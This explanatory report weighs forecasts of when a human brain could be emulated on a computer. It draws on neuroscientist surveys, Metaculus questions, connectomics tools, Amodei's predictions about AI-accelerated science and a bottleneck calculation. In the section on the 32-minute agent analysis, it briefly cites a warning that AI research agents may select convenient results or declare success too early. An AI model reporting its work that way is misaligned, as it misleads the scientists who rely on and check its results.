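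The wider Human Brain Project achieved more for its money, though it did not produce a human brain in a computer. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had brought together 155 organisations from 19 countries, according to the European Commission's *Brain gain* (2023). The Commission credits it with better epilepsy surgery in Marseille, better treatment in Milan for people who have lost consciousness, and a device in Amsterdam that restores some sight to the blind. More than 500 scientists, engineers and clinicians took part, according to the project's own ten-year assessment, *Human Brain Project*. The project also left behind EBRAINS, a shared digital platform that accepted 139 proposals from 27 countries in 2026 for its plans to 2036.

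The sociologist Tara Mahfoud followed the project for most of its life, attending its meetings and spending six months in Markram's laboratory. In *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (Mahfoud, 2026), she describes her book *A Brain for Europe* as a study of the tension between the project's grand ambitions and a scientific community with many different approaches. By her account, neuroscientists were divided partly over what they wanted to learn about the brain. Building a single large model requires everyone to agree on what is worth including, which they did not in 2013.

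The failure of Markram's promise is strong evidence against forecasts that count on computers and money alone. It is weaker evidence against emulation by mid-century, since the project never tried to scan a real brain and copy its wiring, as Sandberg and Bostrom recommend. When the project began, no one had scanned even a whole fly brain in enough detail to do this. Sandberg and Bostrom's own roadmap gives similar reason for caution, though. In 2008 they calculated that computers were already fast enough for fairly detailed emulations of a honey bee, with 950,000 neurons, or of the sea slug *Aplysia*, with 20,000. Eighteen years later nobody has emulated either animal, because the necessary data are still missing.

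### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics seldom give dates, which makes their predictions harder to score, but they have mostly been right about the short term. Dayan's objection to simulating a brain without knowing what to include has held up well. Linden was right that expecting useful uploading by the 2020s was too optimistic, and there is no sign that it will arrive in the 2030s.

Sceptics have done worse when they named a specific feat as impossible. In a 1979 article in *Scientific American*, Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. The 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with its films of active neurons, comes close enough to show that the feat is not impossible, although much of the wiring still needs proofreading and the films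 blur individual spikes. AI can also now predict the shapes of proteins and recognise speech, two examples that critics used against Kurzweil around 2010.

Even well-informed sceptics can get the timing wrong. In 2014 Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus edited or contributed to a book of forecasts that Mineault reread in 2026. Its afterword, which features an imaginary visitor from 2064, predicted that early brain simulations would prove inaccurate and underpowered, and that the public would withdraw its support for a time in the 2020s. The backlash came within a year of publication. Mineault found the book's most reliable forecasts came from people who already had a budget, a detailed plan and an organisation to carry it out. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, for example, said it would catalogue the brain's cell types and connections, and then published the data. No organisation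 has a funded plan of that kind for emulating a human brain.

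## What neuroscientists predict when asked

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 and published the results in *PLOS ONE* in June 2025. Most of their questions were about how brains store long-term memories, but they also asked when the first emulations of a roundworm, a mouse and a human would exist.

The survey went by email to two groups. The first was researchers who had published on engrams or closely related subjects, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied (12.1 percent). The second was drawn from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 percent). Engram researchers got a $75 gift card for finishing the 20-minute questionnaire, and conference attendees got $20. About three quarters of the people who started it answered every required question.

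Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that at least one such emulation would have existed. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
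|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median respondent therefore gives a human brain emulation less than a 10 percent chance of existing by mid-century. If the chance rose steadily from zero in 2024 to 10 percent in 2075, it would be about 4 percent in 2045 and 6 percent in 2055. Even a mouse brain emulation would probably not exist by 2055.

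However, only 10.3 percent of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening. Most respondents would agree with Kurzweil that people could eventually copy a brain, but disagree with him about when.

### What a scan would have to capture

In 2016 several leading memory researchers wrote of a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in particular groups of synapses. The survey partly supports them, since 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details.

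They agreed much less about how fine a scan must be to capture a memory. Most thought a scan could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules but would have to include cell structures about 500 nanometres across. They did not clearly agree about the scales in between, although a majority said a scan would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. That is compatible with memories being stored in synapses, because a synapse's strength depends on molecules such as its receptors. But a standard electron microscope map does not record that much detail.

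Respondents to the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were also divided over whether someone could in principle read a specific, non-trivial memory from a still snapshot of a brain, even one that included every molecule: 45.6 percent agreed and 32.1 percent disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

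Respondents next estimated the chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions could in theory be turned into an emulation that behaved as if it had the original's long-term memories. The preservation method was aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which uses chemicals to fix the tissue in place before cooling it for storage. The median estimate was 40 percent if the only recordings of brain activity came from other members of the species, and 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells.

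For the easier task of decoding at least some memories from the preserved brain, the median was 41 percent, but few respondents may have given an answer close to that. The answers peaked at about 10 percent and about 75 percent, and a statistical test supported the split. Neuroscientists seem to divide into a group that thinks decoding will probably work and a group that thinks it very unlikely. Expertise does not explain the difference. Engram researchers gave a lower median than conference attendees, 30 percent against 50 percent, but there were so few engram researchers that the gap could easily be chance. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, since their own estimates correlated closely with their guesses about what others would say.

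These probabilities are hard to reconcile with the dates. At least half of the respondents who gave dates were 90 percent confident that a human emulation would exist by about 2200. Yet even with the best data considered, the median estimate of the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce the original's memories was only 62 percent. Some respondents may have assumed when giving dates that emulation would eventually succeed, or imagined an emulation that lacked the original's memories. In written comments, some complained that "emulation" was ambiguous or called their own answers wild speculation.

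### How far to trust the survey

More than 90% of those invited did not reply, and those who did may not be typical. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so brain emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. But COSYNE attracts people who build mathematical models of brains, and they may find running a brain on a computer a more natural idea than other neuroscientists do. The engram group is a useful check, but it had only 33 members.

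Respondents could choose only every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 or "never". An answer of 2125 could therefore mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. This imprecision matters little for mid-century predictions, because the options around 2050 were only ten years apart.

Two of the three authors work in brain preservation. Andrew McKenzie is an employee of Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit, according to the preprint's statement of competing interests. Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, which offers to preserve people after death. He owns shares in the company and sits on the board of CryoDAO, the association that funded the survey. Both authors would presumably welcome a high estimate of what a preserved brain retains, so the 40 percent figure deserves more suspicion than the dates. Still, the late dates don't clearly go against their interests,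 because people who expect emulation to arrive after they die have more reason to pay for preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published the questions and all the responses, so anyone can check their analysis.

The survey's age may be a bigger problem. Respondents answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and most of the engram researchers replied before *Nature* published the complete wiring map of the fly brain in October 2024. Such news can change expert opinion quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls finding brain emulation absurd in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. By 2026 Schons thought the map could take about five years and cost $100 million. One reason was PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program released by Google Research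 in May 2025, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives a longer estimate of 10 to 15 years for the same map.

### What emulation specialists expect

People who work on emulation expect it much sooner. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists could fully emulate a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years. It put human emulation "a few decades away" and said scientists now expected it to happen eventually.

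The Allen Institute's article is a news item about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons led that report, and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote it. Schons' essay gives the same range for small animals, so its range is not an independent estimate. The essay gives more precise dates for mammals. Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions.

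Schons calls these timelines optimistic and says they depend on first succeeding with a small brain. The margin of error is ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could move human emulation from the late 2040s to the late 2060s or even the late 2090s. Schons' forecast therefore allows for human emulation by mid-century but does not make it the most likely outcome. Even the latest of these dates is earlier than the survey's median of 2125.

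Other researchers close to the subject are less willing to give a date for humans. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, asked six of its members about uploading. Ila Fiete, who studies neural circuits, thought transferring consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff, a biological engineer, found it hard to imagine with present knowledge but added "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, said researchers do not agree on what a good enough model would be. Another student, Davy Deng, said that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston look suspicious.

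The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked twelve people a different question in 2025, whether anyone will ever understand the brain, and they sounded much gloomier. The centre filed three of their answers under "Never", two under "Not in our lifetime" and two under "Eventually!" Peter Dayan, an early critic of the Human Brain Project, put the chance of a complete understanding at essentially zero, but added that medicine could advance without one. None of the twelve gave a date for emulation, and a copy may not require a full understanding, so their pessimism is weak evidence of when one might arrive.

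### Other surveys and public forecasts

A much larger survey found more scepticism. For *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) emailed about 280,000 researchers in April and May 2025 and analysed answers from 2,657. Only 21.85 percent agreed that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", defined as transferring a human's mental activity to a synthetic device, while 53.9 percent agreed that advances in neuroscience will let people fully understand the human being. Supporters of emulation usually argue that copying a brain will be easier than understanding it, but these neuroscientists seem to expect the opposite.

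When Navarro-Peña and colleagues call their respondents more conservative than those in the earlier survey, they are comparing a share of people, 21.85 percent, with a median probability, 62 percent. If every neuroscientist thought that uploading had a 40 percent chance, none of them would have much reason to agree that it will happen. The earlier survey also asked about what is possible in theory, given excellent data. The larger survey did not ask for dates, and its response rate of 1.39 percent leaves it even more exposed to self-selection.

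Public forecasters fall between the specialists and the wider profession. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on a forecasting website, gives an estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. A related page, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), gives the range around that estimate as January 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters did not rule out mid-century. They had little incentive to be accurate, because their question is not due to be settled until 2300. On the related page, 434 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

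Another Metaculus question is *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In late 2024, 49 forecasters gave a median chance of 1.5 percent, with answers ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent.

AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* reports that 26 technology experts in 2005 gave a median date of 2085 for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Such a machine would not have to copy anyone's brain, and AI has since come much closer to that goal than 2085 would suggest.

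### Why the forecasts differ

Part of the gap comes from what people were asked to predict:

| Forecast | What would count | Central date for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | A generic human brain in a virtual body, built from many people's data | Late 2040s, if all goes well |
| Metaculus | A human brain emulated "in full" | 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A digital brain that behaves just like the particular brain it copies | 2125 |

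Schons excludes models of a specific person with all their memories and personality traits, and calls flawless transfers of identity even more speculative. The survey's definition is closer to uploading, because anyone who knew the original person could expose a generic copy by asking about the past. Some respondents may have allowed extra decades for this. But definitions probably do not explain the whole difference, because Schons also sets a high standard, which includes learning, hormones and some cells other than neurons, and expects the result to behave like a real brain.

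The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about money. Schons estimates what a well-funded programme could achieve, starting with about $100 million for small animals. Survey respondents had to say when an emulation would exist, so they had to allow for the possibility that nobody would pay for one. No one has committed the tens of billions that Schons thinks a human emulation would cost.

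Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who think emulation is hopeless rarely spend their careers on it, and the few hundred who do work on it have an interest in attracting funds. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed an even more committed group, 22 people who work on preserving human bodies for possible revival. Asked the same question about where memories lie, 81 percent chose connections and synaptic strengths, only about ten points more than the neuroscientists. But they gave an average chance of 62 percent that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The neuroscientists' median was 40 percent, even though they were asked about a perfectly preserved brain and real cases often involve hours of decay first. The two forecasting questions are not identical, but the comparison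 suggests that commitment to the field affects forecasts more than it affects beliefs about biology.

Still, specialists may be more optimistic partly because they know more. Schons was a sceptic before spending a year on the subject, and many survey respondents had probably never thought about what a whole brain scan would cost. But because they work outside the field, they may be less likely to underestimate problems that specialists hope to solve.

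Small animals will provide the first test of these predictions. The specialists expect an accurate emulation of a fish or a fly by about 2034, while the median survey respondent put the chance of emulating even a roundworm by 2035 at only about 10 percent. The worm's twisting body makes its neurons hard to record, so it is not simply an easier case than the fly. If nobody has a convincing emulation of any animal by the mid-2030s, Schons' dates for mice and humans will have to move later too.

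## Whether AI could speed up brain research

Replication could come earlier than all these dates if AI takes over much of the research. The strongest current argument for replication by mid-century is that AI will soon do decades of neuroscience in a few years. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 may have taken some of this speedup into account, but they answered before AI's largest advances.

### Amodei's forecast

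In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and that neuroscience would speed up just as much. Amodei has worked in both fields. He counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought could come as early as 2026.

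Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Examples from neuroscience include expansion microscopy and optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that a large supply of capable AI researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He expects these AIs to design experiments, direct robots or people to run them, and analyse the data.

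He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but expects technical and social obstacles to keep it outside the 5-to-10-year window.

That still leaves room for a mid-century date. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, the five-to-ten-year period would end between 2032 and 2037, at least eight years before 2045. The survey's median date for a human emulation was 2125, about a century after respondents gave it. If they assumed research would continue at its ordinary pace, a tenfold speed-up from 2027 would bring the date forward to about 2037. The weakest part of this estimate is the factor of ten, which Amodei himself calls a guess.

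Kurzweil's timetable depends on AI too. He expects human-level machines in 2029 and uploading in the early 2040s, which gives AI more than a decade to help design the nanobots that would scan the brain. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 critical account of his ideas that shares its title with Amodei's essay, quotes his claim that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". That averages 200 times the ordinary rate, much faster than Amodei forecasts.

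### Tracing neurons

AI has already removed much of the labour from tracing neurons through brain images, one stage of brain mapping. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) said that the main obstacle was interpreting the images automatically, rather than taking them. The program it described started from a point inside a neuron and worked outwards, deciding which neighbouring parts of the image belonged to the same cell. It was about ten times as accurate as earlier deep-learning methods.

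FlyWire's volunteers and staff still spent an estimated 33 working years proofreading the female fly's brain, or about 28 minutes per neuron. According to *Autoproof* (2025), nobody can check every part of a tracing this large, so teams ration their effort and stop when enough of the synapses belong to neurons they can identify. Software now makes some of the corrections too, including the tool described in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025).

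Google's PATHFINDER generates possible ways to join the fragments of a neuron and scores each by how plausible the resulting shape is. In a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier method. It lets people proofread up to 84 times as fast, which would cut the Wellcome Trust's estimate of the cost of proofreading a mouse brain to between $80 million and $250 million.

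Proofreading a whole human brain would still take far too much work. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they proofread in the cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Working 84 times as fast would cut this to 3.6 billion hours, or 1.8 million working years. Software would have to improve another thousandfold for 1,800 people to finish in a year. Given the progress since 2018, it could well improve that much before mid-century.

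As tracing gets cheaper, taking the images becomes the larger problem. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the female fly's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The male fly's map took ten years, according to Darth Sahara's *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. The LessWrong analysis estimates that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging one at the same rate would take roughly 190,000 years of microscope time, however well software could read the images.

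### Predicting neural activity

AI can also learn to predict what living neurons will do. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google Research and its partners released in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva. Models have to use a stretch of this recording to predict every neuron's activity over about the next 30 seconds. The first models did better than simple methods, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its average level of activity, but their predictions could still be much more accurate. Researchers are also mapping the synapses of the same fish, so modellers will be able to test how much knowing the wiring improves their predictions.

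In the same year, Andreas Tolias's group published a model of the mouse visual cortex in *Nature*. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos. It could predict how neurons would respond to unfamiliar kinds of images, such as moving dots and noise patterns. It also needed little extra data to work for a new mouse.

Such models can save time in the laboratory. In 2019 Tolias's group used an earlier model to design the image that should excite each neuron most. When the group showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded more strongly than they did to comparison images. Finding them by trial and error on the animals would have taken far too long. However, both ZAPBench's models and the mouse model learn to match activity without copying the circuits that produce it. They are therefore simulations rather than early versions of an emulation,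 though they may speed up the research needed to build one.

### Thirty-two minutes of analysis

A result from October 2026 shows that AI can speed up some parts of research more than others. Scientists had already used CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*. OpenAI, Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI then gave the results to 1,946 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In 32 minutes, the agents analysed the data, searched the literature and proposed explanations for scientists to test. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the method as a way to find clues about diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

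PerturbAI estimated that people would have needed several months to a year to do the same tasks one after another, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). Experts who did not know which system had written which report preferred the agent group's explanations to a single agent's 75 percent of the time. But no one timed the agents against a human team, and the experts judged how promising the explanations were without testing whether they were true. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* adds that the study does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

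Producing the data had taken months. If it took six months, and human analysis would have taken another year, the agents cut the project from 18 months to six. The analysis was about 16,000 times as fast, but the whole project was only three times as fast. Laboratory tests had not yet begun.

AI that speeds up analysis can also produce mistakes faster. Poldrack (2026) warns in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* that agents may select convenient results or declare success too early. On brain-imaging tasks, seven AI models picked the right tool on their first choice only 23.3 percent of the time. This rose to 93.6 percent when they used Brain Researcher, a system of rules and checks. Their score for grounding that others could verify was still only 22 percent with the system, up from 4.6 percent.

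### What AI's success in mathematics shows

AI's record in other fields is a reason to take Amodei seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of such a success by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

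This should make people less confident that AI cannot do some kind of scientific thinking, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly AI can do science that depends on experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can check a mathematical answer at almost no cost, often as soon as an AI produces it, so the AI can try huge numbers of answers. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A false idea about how synapses store memories might survive for years because nobody has the animals or instruments to test it.

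Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So people underestimated what AI could do on a computer more than its effects on the rest of the world.

AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd found that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years also took up to three times as long, it could become 15 to 30 years, ending between 2042 and 2057 if counted from 2027. Errors in short forecasts may not carry over to long ones, but if they do, even slight optimism could push the predicted progress past mid-century.

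### A bottleneck calculation

How much AI can shorten a research programme depends on the parts it cannot speed up. Suppose that copying a human brain would take another 60 years at the ordinary pace. Let *a* be the share of that time spent on analysis, including planning, programming and interpreting results. The rest is physical work, such as raising animals, preparing tissue and running microscopes. If AI makes analysis *s* times as fast and physical work *r* times as fast, the time needed is

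T = 60 × (a/s + (1 − a)/r)

If analysis takes half of the programme's 60 years, and AI makes only that half ten times as fast, the programme takes 3 + 30 = 33 years. Starting in 2027, it would finish in 2060 instead of 2087. Even if analysis were instant, the remaining work would take 30 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

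| Share of time spent on analysis | Analysis 10× as fast | Analysis 100× as fast | Analysis 10×, physical work 2× | Analysis 10×, physical work 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.5 years | 45.2 years | 24 years | 16.5 years |
| 50% | 33 years | 30.3 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| 75% | 19.5 years | 15.5 years | 12 years | 9.5 years |

The programme could take no more than 18 years to finish by 2045, or 28 years to finish by 2055. In the middle row, making analysis 100 times faster instead of ten saves less than three years, while doubling the speed of physical work saves 15. With the tenfold gain in analysis, physical work would need to be only 20 percent faster to meet the 2055 deadline. If the programme would otherwise take 100 years, split evenly between analysis and physical work, the same tenfold gain would reduce it to 55 years. Tripling the speed of physical work as well would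 reduce it to about 22.

AI could plausibly speed up physical work, because much of it depends on instrument design. For example, scanning a human brain with expansion microscopy would currently take about 900,000 years of microscope time. According to the LessWrong analysis, some existing microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail to trace every connection. If AI helped engineers combine that speed with the necessary detail, the total would fall to about 16,000 years. Buying more microscopes would then shorten the scan.

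Some delays in brain research are harder to avoid. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and an animal cannot form a month-old memory in less than a month. Running more experiments at once does not help when researchers need the result of one to design the next.

Human checking could also become a bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which programmers with AI assistants wrote more code but finished no more software, because human review offset the gains. If people still had to spend five of the 30 analysis years checking results at their usual speed, the 33-year programme would take 37.5 years. Neuroscience laboratories are only starting to decide how to use such tools, and The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* (2026) calls for policies to guide their use.

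### Emulation after human-level AI

The LessWrong analysis applies similar reasoning to each step of an emulation. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but thinks human emulation would be decades away without it. The author largely agrees with Schons, who doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another, with chemistry and physics setting the pace. Once AI had surpassed people at research, however, the author thinks the remaining work could take about a year:

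| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Work out the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and test the result | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2 to 4 months |

These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months, which looks too short. Scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, even using the faster ones. Scanning it in four months would take 48,000, and in two months 96,000. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The author expects the new microscopes to be ready by the time the earlier steps are finished, which would mean increasing production more than a hundredfold within months.

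The first step may be even harder. Nobody has tried to work out the complete learning rules for even one type of neuron. The author estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not know how many would be enough. A copy with mistakes in these rules could seem normal for a few minutes and then learn or feel like someone on a powerful drug. The author expects an emulation to run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, so watching a copy for one year of its own life would take at least ten weeks.

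The estimates are also rough, and the author produced many of them with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They could understate progress in the years before AGI. The author accepts that funding on the scale of the AI industry's would bring emulation forward, but considers such funding unlikely. Schons similarly argues that success depends on industrialising the whole process of neuroscience, which is now done in scattered university laboratories.

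Even so, the timetable could be far off and still allow for a mid-century date. If AGI arrived in 2036 and the three steps took about 17 years, ten times the author's upper estimate, a human emulation would be ready around 2053. That assumes someone would pay for the work and start it immediately.

### Machine intelligence without the neural code

AI has weakened one reason to fund brain replication. Some researchers once hoped that copying the brain would be a practical way to build intelligent machines, but engineers have built very capable ones without solving the neural code. According to the LessWrong analysis, neural networks drew heavily on neuroscience, but the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and backpropagation (the standard method for adjusting a network's connections during training) drew nothing from it. The analysis's average estimate is that neuroscience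 adds about 3 percent to AI's rate of progress, and the single most likely value is zero.

The Singularity therefore does not have to wait for neuroscience, even if Horgan's unsolved code remains an obstacle to uploading.

Some people think the two fields are more closely connected. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving 5 to 95 percent of emulation's problems would mainly help people build more powerful AI, and so increase the danger from it. In a reply on LessWrong, a commenter agreed about much emulation research but thought mapping whole brains could do more good than harm. Brain research might still give AI an unexpected breakthrough, but developers are making rapid progress without one.

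Findings from AI research can also inform neuroscience. Amodei points out that artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and mentions a mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and later in mice. He suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate will not matter for most of the interesting questions about how brains compute. If he is right, neuroscientists could explain the mind more easily, but copying a particular person would still require many of those details.

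Emulations would also be poor value as workers. The LessWrong analysis estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. AI would cost even less. People might still want emulations for medical research, to study the mind or to survive death. The analysis puts the cost of equipment for the fastest scan at about $10 billion, which a few of the world's richest people could afford on their own.
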